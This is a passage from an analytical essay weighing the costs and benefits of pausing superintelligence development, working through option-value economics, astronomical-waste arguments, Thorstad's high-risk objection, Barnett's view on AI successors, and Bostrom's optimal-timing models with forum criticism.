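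Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think this is too pessimistic. They argue that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary for the result, so a case that fails the condition may still favour flexibility. This is a fair point about preferences that meet the condition only at some levels of consumption. It doesn't seem to help where relative risk aversion is constant and above 1, because there Gollier and colleagues show that information weakens the case for flexibility unless the irreversibility rule prevents this. Narain and colleagues accept that the result fails in the household case, but they regard it as a special case. They attribute the failure to a strong wish to keep consumption even over time rather than to dislike of risk as such.

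They also point out that doing less isn't always the flexible choice. Epstein had studied a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can still adjust its output over a wide range, but otherwise it needs more machines to do so. Similarly, a country that stops all work on AI may lose some of the skills it would need to respond to what it learns.

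The results on matters of degree apply to AI harms that build up gradually. A company that expects much better safety tests next year might reasonably move a little faster now if it could compensate by slowing down later. In Gollier and colleagues' model, people can always compensate by cutting back later, at least until consumption reaches zero. A launch that might kill everyone is closer to the all-or-nothing choice in the worked example, where the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting.

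### Sunk costs on both sides

The worked example also assumes that waiting commits nobody to anything. Real precautions often do commit people, as with the power company that replaces its coal plants. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the resulting conflict for pollution. Those who want to wait can appeal to option value because the cost of a policy is sunk once it is adopted. But those who want to act early can appeal to it too, because pollution that stays in the air for a century is also irreversible, and preventing it brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

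Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, people will learn whether that figure will be $10 or $30 from then on, which are equally likely. Under an ordinary analysis, the benefit of acting now is $2.5 billion, so the policy should be adopted. But waiting ten years, and acting only if the damage is high, is worth $87 million more than acting now.

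Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. Pindyck had assumed that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage lasts longer and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. Acting now is also worth $98 million more if the government can later cancel the policy and recover 90 percent of its cost. The two options break even when it can recover about 75 percent.

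The second reversal is the closest these models come to the correctability asymmetry. If people can lift a precaution later and recover most of what they gave up, they should take it immediately and learn more afterwards. A pause in AI development only partly fits this description. A government can end the pause and the computers will still be there, but people won't recover the benefits they missed in the meantime.

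Pindyck also found that more uncertainty can favour delay. If the later damage is either $0 or $40 a ton, the average is still $20, but waiting is worth $506 million more than acting immediately. The government adopts the policy in the bad case whether or not it waits, so waiting helps only in the good case, where it avoids a useless expense. The added uncertainty makes the good case better, and so makes waiting more valuable. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle". The launch example is the reverse, because the government there regrets acting early only if the news is bad. Great uncertainty is therefore an argument for caution only once someone has identified which act people couldn't reverse.

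Economists who put both irreversibilities into one model have mostly found that the sunk cost of the policy matters more. Pindyck reports that when Charles Kolstad made the cost of policy at least partly sunk, the effect of uncertainty on early emissions became ambiguous. Kolstad later found in a simulation that the two irreversibilities together called for weaker controls, according to a survey in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009). Fisher and Narain reached the same result in a simulation of climate change. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims also describes the economic irreversibility as often the larger of the two. In a version of Pindyck's model where pollution never disappears and people can act at any time, a policy was worth adopting only once its benefits were more than twice its cost.

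This is evidence against assuming that irreversibility favours precaution. But in some of these models, irreversible damage has very little effect on the results. Kolstad's simulation represented it by ruling out negative emissions, which society never wanted anyway, so the limit made no difference. Pommeret and Prieur make a similar point about Pindyck's model, where the damage is irreversible but produces no option value.

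In their own model, both kinds of irreversibility have an effect, and they found the reverse. If the policy costs about $27 per ton of carbon dioxide, society should pollute less than if it ignored both. The two effects would cancel out only if the cost fell to about $10. Even in this model, though, greater uncertainty makes it best to adopt the one-off clean-up policy later.

So the models don't show that either irreversibility generally outweighs the other. They also provide little evidence about extinction. Pindyck describes one by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe can arrive at random and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. This uncertainty had very little effect because it acted only like a higher discount rate, with people giving less weight to a future they might not see. People in the model can make the catastrophe less likely by polluting less, but they get no warning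 before it strikes, so the case is rather like the worked example at r = 0.

### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

Some opponents of an AI pause object that the option-value argument would also have justified delaying the industrial revolution and most other material and moral progress. Every large change is hard to reverse, they say, and people always know more later.

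This is a good objection to the rule "delay large changes in case you learn something". The theorem doesn't contain that rule, because its result depends on how much people will learn, what they lose by delaying and whether they can withdraw. On all of these, the case for delaying the industrial revolution was weak. Ten years of waiting in 1760 would have taught people very little about its main harms. They learned about factory work and coal smoke by experiencing them, and physicists had no experimental evidence that carbon dioxide traps heat until the 1850s. In the example, r would have been close to zero, and waiting would have lost by 12 to 20.

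Early factories were also easier to correct than a superintelligence might be. Mills opened one at a time, most of the world could watch what happened in Britain, and parliaments later limited working hours. Nobody had reason to think a spinning machine might kill everyone. Each decade of delay would also have prolonged a world in which most people were very poor and many children died young.

A good outcome doesn't show that a decision was wise. In the worked example, launching at once goes well four times out of five, but waiting is worth more than three times as much. Defenders of a pause sometimes answer that caution might likewise have been the right attitude during the industrial revolution, before people knew it would turn out well. But the same argument would justify any delay, so they also need to support it with details of the case.

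Two of those details are awkward for the defenders. Much of what people know about the dangers of AI comes from building and using it, as it did with factories, so anyone who wants a pause should be able to say what research would continue during it and what it might find. People in 1760 would also surely have underestimated the loss from delay, since nobody expected living standards to rise as far as they did, and people may be making the same mistake about AI now. In the example, this mistake hardly matters if waiting is certain to reveal a danger, because the loss from waiting one period could rise from 10 to 75 before launching became the better choice. If waiting reveals a danger only a quarter of the time, the limit is below 19, and waiting would be the wrong decision if the true loss were twice the estimate.

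## How much does delay cost if all future generations count?

People who underestimate the cost of a delay may wait when they should go ahead. In absolute terms, the cost is largest on an impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as those alive now, because delaying a beneficial technology also holds back everyone who might have lived in a bigger and better future. Bostrom planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from this point of view too, but left that analysis for later work. He had already made the main argument in 2003.

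### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out that stars are burning with nobody using their energy. If people will one day live around those stars, every second of delay wastes energy that could have supported them. Bostrom supposed that the local supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. He estimated that every second of delay loses roughly 100 trillion potential lives.

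Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. A delay uses up a small part of a very long future, while an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

To see where this comes from, suppose that the future would last a billion years, that each year in it would be equally valuable, and that humanity has a chance p of surviving to enjoy it. Going ahead now is worth p × 1 billion years. A delay of D years that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth (p + 0.01) × (1 billion − D). The two are equal when

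D = 10 million ÷ (p + 0.01).

People should accept a delay of up to 10 million years if it makes humanity's survival certain. If it raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent, they should accept about 12 million years, because delaying loses nothing in the cases where humanity would have died out anyway.

The number of people who could live around the stars doesn't affect this result. If each future year had a thousand times as many people, the loss from delay would be a thousand times larger, but so would the loss from extinction. On this view, therefore, critics of delay can't strengthen their case by describing a more populous future.

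The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, looked at a different loss. Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of a signal sent today at the speed of light, and about three of them drop out every year. Nobody can ever get them back, but they are only about one five-billionth of the total, and it would take 50 million years to lose 1 percent. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved humanity's chance of setting out by even one part in 5 billion. (All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.)

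The losses in both calculations are permanent, so the argument works only because they are bounded, meaning small in proportion to the whole. A loss of three galaxies a year is still enormous in absolute terms.

The argument for delay also works only if the delay ends. A permanent ban on a technology that humanity needs to reach most of its potential would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent, and a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. People who accept Bostrom's arithmetic therefore have much more reason to worry about whether a pause will end than about how long it lasts.

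### The future as the area under a curve

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the date when the future ends doesn't depend on what people do now. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord shows how much the result depends on this assumption. He plots the value of each moment of humanity's future against time, so the area under the curve is the future's total value. If all kinds of progress happened a year sooner, the whole curve would shift one year to the left.

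What this adds depends on what happens at the right-hand end. Suppose that a year at today's level is worth 1 and a year at humanity's final level is worth 1,000. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, then moving progress forward by a year removes a year at today's level and adds one at the final level. That is a gain of 999. In Ord's notation, where v₀ is the value of a year now, v_τ is the value of a year at the end and δt is the number of years gained, the gain is approximately

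(v_τ − v₀) × δt.

But faster progress might also bring the end forward, for instance if people will sooner or later invent a technology that kills them all. They then reach every stage a year sooner, including the last one. They lose a year at today's level and get nothing in exchange, so the change is approximately

−v₀ × δt,

or a loss of 1. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a plainer version of the argument, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

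Delay reverses these effects, so a year's delay loses 999 if the end date is fixed and gains 1 if it moves with progress. Ord doesn't say which is more likely. He argues that historians can show that progress has made lives better without showing that it won't also make the future shorter. He describes himself as a natural optimist who would like to see someone close this gap in the case for progress.

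But the gain of 1 is a weak argument for pausing AI, because it comes from delaying everything equally, so the same danger arrives a year later. Advocates of a pause want AI to wait while safety research and institutions move ahead, which Ord calls differential progress. His simple shift of the curve doesn't cover this kind of change, which might push the end back by much more than a year or prevent it.

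The model is more useful for estimating the loss from a pause. The loss of 999 is based on the assumption that humanity stays a year behind forever. If people catch up later, the loss depends on how good things are when they do. If they catch up while a year is still worth only 10, the loss from a year's delay is 9. Catching up that early seems a reasonable hope after a short pause, because researchers could keep building better computers and working on other sciences in the meantime.

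A pause could also do lasting damage. If it left behind institutions that made every later year 1 percent worse, the loss would be 1 percent of the whole future, about as bad as a 1 percent fall in the chance of survival. In Ord's terms, the pause would lower the curve as well as delay it, and the loss would grow with the length of the future. The loss from a pause is therefore proportionally tiny only if the pause causes nothing but delay. Ord doubts that many improvements or harms of this kind would last, since later generations would usually have made the same improvement anyway or could undo the harm. The most plausible exception is a change made shortly before a society's values become locked in.

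### Discounting, and whether a delay reduces the risk

Ord and Bostrom give a benefit the same weight whenever it arrives. Economists often give later benefits less weight, which greatly shortens the delay worth accepting. If people discount the value of future lives by 1 percent a year, a delay that raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent is worth accepting only if it lasts at most a little over a year. A ten-year delay would have to raise the chance to about 88 percent.

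Discounting money is reasonable, because people in fifty years will probably be richer, so a dollar will probably matter less to them than a dollar does now. But the curve measures value itself, and discounting value would mean caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. Ord says that people don't seem to feel this way about benefits to others, even if they are impatient about their own, and that most moral philosophers reject it. At 1 percent a year, a death in a thousand years would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a death today, which is hard to defend.

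The calculation also depends on the delay reducing the risk. With a billion-year future, a ten-year pause has to raise the chance of survival by only about one in 100 million to be worthwhile. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause that precisely, though defenders of a pause sometimes treat this as an easy test. If the pause instead raises the risk by one in a million, perhaps because other dangers build up in the meantime, it is a bad idea by a wide margin.

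So by this argument, the length of a delay hardly matters compared with its effect on existential risk. Bostrom concluded that people should minimise existential risk, which would mean hurrying if that were safer.

### Does a high risk make the future less valuable?

One reason to give the distant future less weight is that humanity might not survive that long. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses this point in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason than they think to regard reducing it as astronomically important.

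Suppose that each century is worth v and that in every century there is a chance r that humanity dies out. The next century is then worth (1 − r)v in expectation, the one after it (1 − r)²v, and so on. Added up, the future is worth

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 0.1 percent a century, this is nearly a thousand centuries' worth of value. At 20 percent, which is close to some well-known estimates for this century, it is only four centuries' worth. At that level of risk, humanity would probably die out within the next few centuries even if it survived this one.

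This removes most of the benefit Bostrom found in reducing risk by one percentage point. If humanity survives this century, it gains that century and an expected four more. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent is therefore worth 1 percent of five centuries, or five years of value, compared with Bostrom's figure of more than 10 million years.

Growth raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Even if the value of a century grew with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now was worth a hundred times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would be worth less than five times the present century. Reducing the risk in every century doesn't add much either. If every century had the same value v, cutting the risk by a tenth in all future centuries at once would be worth only five-ninths of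 v.

These results cast doubt on the claim that reducing existential risk is worth almost any sacrifice, but they weaken the case for a short pause much less. If a ten-year pause cut this century's risk from 20 to 15 percent, it would gain 25 years of value by the same formula, and the delay would almost certainly lose no more than ten.

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between acquiring the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity gets through, the future may be very long. Thorstad calculates how this would change the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. The table gives his results in centuries' worth of value.

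| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reply works if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years holds only if the risk falls almost immediately to around one in 10 million per century and stays there.

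Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would make the risk hundreds of times lower. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk approaches zero. In the model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but they may well not, since each country would rather leave the expense to others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligence, since one that had already taken control of Earth could presumably defeat a small colony on Mars too.

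He leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper, but this is the most important case here. If a safe superintelligence could prevent wars and engineered pandemics, most of the remaining danger might lie in building it, and a civilisation that built it safely could have a very long future. People who expect this have a strong reason to get it right the first time, but the other dangers will continue while they wait.

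Humanity's future can also be long in expectation even if humanity will almost certainly die out before the end of the period considered. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a risk of 0.001 percent every thousand years, which leaves a chance of only about 0.0045 percent of surviving for a billion years. At that rate humanity would still last for 100 million years on average, so raising the chance of survival now by one percentage point would add about a million years in expectation.

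Someone who is unsure whether the risk will fall should average over the possibilities. If there is a 1 percent chance that surviving this century leads to a billion-year future, that chance alone makes survival worth 10 million years, and raising the odds of survival by one percentage point is worth 100,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the whole result comes from an outcome that the person thinks is very unlikely. By similar reasoning, Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. Even the mathematician Olle Häggström, who strongly opposes rushing to superintelligence, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* feeling uneasy at the thought of politicians taking that literally. Defenders of a ten-year pause don't need this reasoning. They need to show that the future would last some centuries and that the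 pause would cut the risk by a few percentage points, and the second is much harder to show.

### Would a future without humans be worth less?

The remaining assumption is that a catastrophe would destroy most, though not necessarily all, of the future's value. Ord treats the value left after an existential catastrophe as zero, but notes that if a tenth of the future's value survived, reducing the risk would be worth only 10 percent less.

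The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that far more than a tenth might survive. An asteroid that killed everyone could leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AIs that killed or displaced humanity would still exist and might settle the galaxy themselves. A utilitarian is supposed to care about the welfare of all sentient beings, whatever they are made of. Barnett therefore argues that the usual case for delaying AI relies on a preference for the human species and isn't really utilitarian. He doesn't deny that the deaths of everyone now alive would be terrible. But every generation dies and is replaced, and he doubts that replacement by AIs would be much worse for the long-run future than replacement by other humans.

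He accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs wouldn't be conscious or would cause great suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely try to show either.

Some of Barnett's critics reply that the burden of proof is on him. They say the claim that a civilisation of AIs would be about as valuable as a human one is a strong one, and that calling the opposing view speciesist is no evidence for it. People know that humans can have lives worth living, but nobody knows whether an AI has experiences at all, or whether its preferences matter morally. Other critics say that people can judge the future only by their own values. Children inherit much of their parents' culture and biology, so they will probably care about many of the same things, but AIs may not. Barnett answers that future AIs won't be random minds, because people will train them on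 human writing, and that companies have strong economic reasons to make them more like persons.

The arithmetic supports Barnett's objection less than it first appears to. If a civilisation of AIs would be 90 percent as valuable as a human one, and the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about a million years. At 99 percent, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 100,000 years. The objection defeats the case for a ten-year pause in this way only if the AIs' future would be, on average, at least as good as humanity's or too close to it to tell apart.

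Barnett can accept this because he thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical. The AIs' civilisation might be much better or worse than a human one, and he sees too little evidence to prefer either. If so, the enormous numbers don't help, because nobody knows whether they count as a gain or a loss.

But even when people are equally uncertain about two outcomes, one can be easier to reverse than the other. If humans stay in control and later find out that AIs can have wonderful lives, they can create as many AIs as they like, or even hand the future over to them. If AIs replace humanity and turn out to feel nothing, no human will be left to reverse it. This is the argument from option value again, so it depends on whether people can learn which minds matter morally and are willing to act on the answer. Ten more years of research may settle very little about consciousness. Barnett also worries that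 delay could instead entrench human values worse than those the AIs would have had.

Barnett would rather base the decision on consequences that people can estimate with some confidence. He thinks these are mainly the effects on people alive now, many of whom could die of old age or disease during a long pause.

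## Are deaths during a delay an uncorrectable loss?

About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year, and nobody can undo the deaths that a superintelligence would have prevented. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the most detailed case that delay causes uncorrectable losses. It calculates how long people alive now should be willing to wait if they care only about how long and how well they live. Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds and whether the world is a simulation.

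### The 97 percent threshold

The simplest version is a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

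If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because a failed launch costs the average person 40 years, while never launching costs them 1,360. Measured in years of life for people who already exist, excessive caution is the larger error by a factor of 34.

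The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence didn't cure ageing and added only 20 years, the average person would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67 percent. Even 33 percent is far more risk than most advocates of a pause would accept, but nearly all of the difference between 33 and 97 percent comes from the assumption about ageing.

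In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable". The figure is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and it leaves out the option of waiting.

### When to stop waiting

People can usually wait while researchers make a launch safer, but they might die in the meantime, like a heart patient who holds out for a better surgeon. Each person cares about the chance of living to see a safe launch, which is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch is safe. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving and raises the chance of a safe launch. It is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is larger than the chance of dying that year.

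Let m be the yearly chance of dying, p the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which research removes the remaining risk. Waiting is worthwhile while

r × p ÷ (1 − p) > m,

so people should stop when p has fallen to

m ÷ (m + r).

Someone with an average of 40 years left has a 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, chance of dying each year. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.105 (slightly more than 0.10 because the formula treats progress as continuous). Waiting then stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19 percent.

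Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and a year of research cuts it to 45 percent. The chance of a safe launch rises from 50 to 55 percent, a relative improvement of 10 percent, which is well worth a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Once the risk is down to 19 percent, another year cuts it only to about 17 percent. The chance of a safe launch then rises from 81 to 83 percent, a relative improvement of roughly 2.4 percent, which no longer makes up for the chance of dying. At this rate of progress, the risk takes about nine years to fall from 50 to 19 percent.

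This calculation leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait. Bostrom includes that value and gets 9.4 years. The table gives some of the waits in his basic model.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
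| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A forum reader who rebuilt the model spotted the mistake, and Bostrom's formula bears the reader out.)

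Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, so a short wait is enough. If research is very slow, the added safety doesn't make up for the deaths during the wait. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch by only about 1 percent, which isn't worth a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the meantime. Under the model, it is best to launch at once in this case, even with a 50 percent chance that everyone dies.

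Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with an earlier timing rule of the same kind, but for humanity as a whole. Binder weighs the state risk of waiting, which accumulates over time, against the step risk of launching, which comes from the transition itself, regardless of its speed. The best time to launch is again when the proportional yearly gain in safety equals m, the yearly danger of waiting. But m is now the chance that something else wipes out humanity in a given year, which is presumably far smaller than a person's chance of dying.

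### How many people would die during the wait?

Bostrom's model gives people of every age the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths early on. Most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. If 62 million people die each year out of about eight billion, the yearly death rate is about 0.8 percent, less than a third of what the model assumes. In the model, 22 percent of the people now alive die during a ten-year wait, compared with about 8 percent at today's death rate.

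With m at 0.8 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7 percent. That takes about 19 years instead of nine if the risk starts at 50 percent, and about ten years instead of a few months if it starts at 20 percent. The true figures are a little lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, Bostrom's count of daily deaths seems to support considerably longer waits than his tables do, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

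### Discounting, longer lives and the worst off

Bostrom adds several refinements to the basic model. The next table shows how they change the best wait when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
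| People discount their future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a safe launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A safe launch would then give people less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the 97 percent threshold falls to about 44 percent. Discounting matters most where research is slow. At an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, it lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years. But if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people also want that better life sooner, so discounting can shorten the wait.

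The last row takes into account that ten more years mean less to someone who will live to 1,390 than to someone who will die at 30. As Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He assumes, based on research in health economics, that the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74. By that formula, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years. Researchers estimated figures like 0.74 for lives of ordinary length, so nobody knows how well they apply to a life of a thousand years.

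Some people think a life is more or less complete at seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would significantly lengthen the best wait, because young people would be risking valuable years to gain years of little value. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live at 85, but weaker evidence about how much they would risk at 30 for the chance to live to 500.

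The best length of delay also differs from person to person. Someone with about ten years left has around a 10 percent chance of dying each year. In the example with an initial risk of 50 percent, they should want to launch after three months. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a good one. Bostrom concludes that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want an earlier launch, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. He thinks concern for family makes little difference overall, because grandparents want to protect their grandchildren, but grandchildren also want their grandparents to live.

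The argument about the worst off assumes that they would get the new medicine. A forum reader objected that the paper assumes everyone would get the longer life, although rich people or rich countries might keep it for themselves. Suppose only a tenth of people got it. Average life expectancy after a safe launch would still be 176 years, and the threshold would still be 77 percent. But the other nine tenths, probably including most of the poor, would be risking their lives without gaining any years. Giving priority to the worst off would then be a reason to wait for some assurance that they would share in the benefits.

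### A short pause just before deployment

The basic model assumes that safety research always goes at the same speed. Bostrom expects it to go much faster once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers, who until then have only weaker systems to work on, can study this one under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. He supposes that they would remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for just under four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

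With these figures, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 20 or 50 percent when the system first exists, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Both lengths come directly from the assumptions, since the second fast period ends at 1.3 years and the third period ends at 6.3. The model gives a good reason to keep pausing until safety research slows down, but the timing of that slowdown is a guess. A launch after 1.3 years would still be unsafe by ordinary standards, because a risk of 50 percent would have fallen only to about 26 percent.

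If people can also choose when to build the system, the same reasoning often favours building it sooner, so that the period of fast safety research starts earlier. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today, the system would otherwise take five years to arrive, and safety research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. The best plan in the model is to build the system immediately, if possible, and launch it after 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and one reader compared it to driving fast towards a cliff and turning at the last second.

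Bostrom is surely right that a year spent studying the actual system could be worth more than a year spent studying its predecessors. But the plan depends on people stopping once they have built something enormously valuable, and anyone who doubts they would stop has a reason to pause earlier. Bostrom also lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

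He also considers a version in which people don't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals the current risk. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

Tests lengthened the wait in some cases and shortened it in others. With the research speeds given above, they raised the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. When research in the third period removed 10 percent of the risk each year instead of 5, tests cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Tests left people better off in both cases, but by less than 4 percent. The tests in the model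 are infrequent and can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, so better tests would presumably help more. Even good tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

Waiting does harm in these models because people keep dying at the present rate. If other medical research cured ageing first, the best pause would be much longer. Bostrom calculates that, with an initial risk of 50 percent, it would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the yearly risk of dying fell to 1 in 1,400 before deployment. If people also discounted their future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3, it would be nearly 15 years.

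A forum reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he models the speed of safety research in great detail. Other readers mentioned cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If cryonics works, deaths during a delay might not be final.

Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks there is at least a fair chance that existing preservation methods are already good enough, but hardly anyone signs up for them. He thinks longevity medicine would be easier to spread, but technical progress has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. His answer is reasonable, but it does not resolve the reader's complaint.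 A 30-year-old with a good chance of seeing ageing cured without superintelligence has much less reason to risk an early launch than the main tables imply.

### The objections to counting only existing people

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the sharpest criticism, which is that the paper leaves out some people's interests. In the comments, he called its moral view "deeply sociopathic". He argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. He also complained that the paper states some conclusions without qualification, such as that surgery is the right analogy.

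Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complex view, or deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", where people who are unsure about ethics give each theory some influence over their decisions. He had already written several papers from the impersonal view, including "Astronomical Waste", and thinks philosophers should work out what follows from each serious position separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

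Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. He thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another commenter doubted that ordinary people care so strongly, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly about human extinction didn't rate it as uniquely bad. The survey is evidence that most people don't share Bostrom's earlier concern with the far future, but it doesn't show that they give the future no weight at all, which is what the model requires.

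Häggström thinks the restriction to existing people gives Bostrom a way to deny responsibility. If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that they merely follow from the person-affecting view. Meanwhile, Häggström worries, the paper might encourage policymakers and AI companies to rush. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar prediction on the forum, and Bostrom conceded it was plausible. This is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, though it isn't a reason to think the calculations are wrong.

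Kulveit also argued that the model misrepresents existing people, who want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to do well and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for parents offsets some of the concern for children, and that AI could help people understand the world. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off. That seems to concede a lot, since a person-affecting view that respects what existing people want would have to count this wish now.

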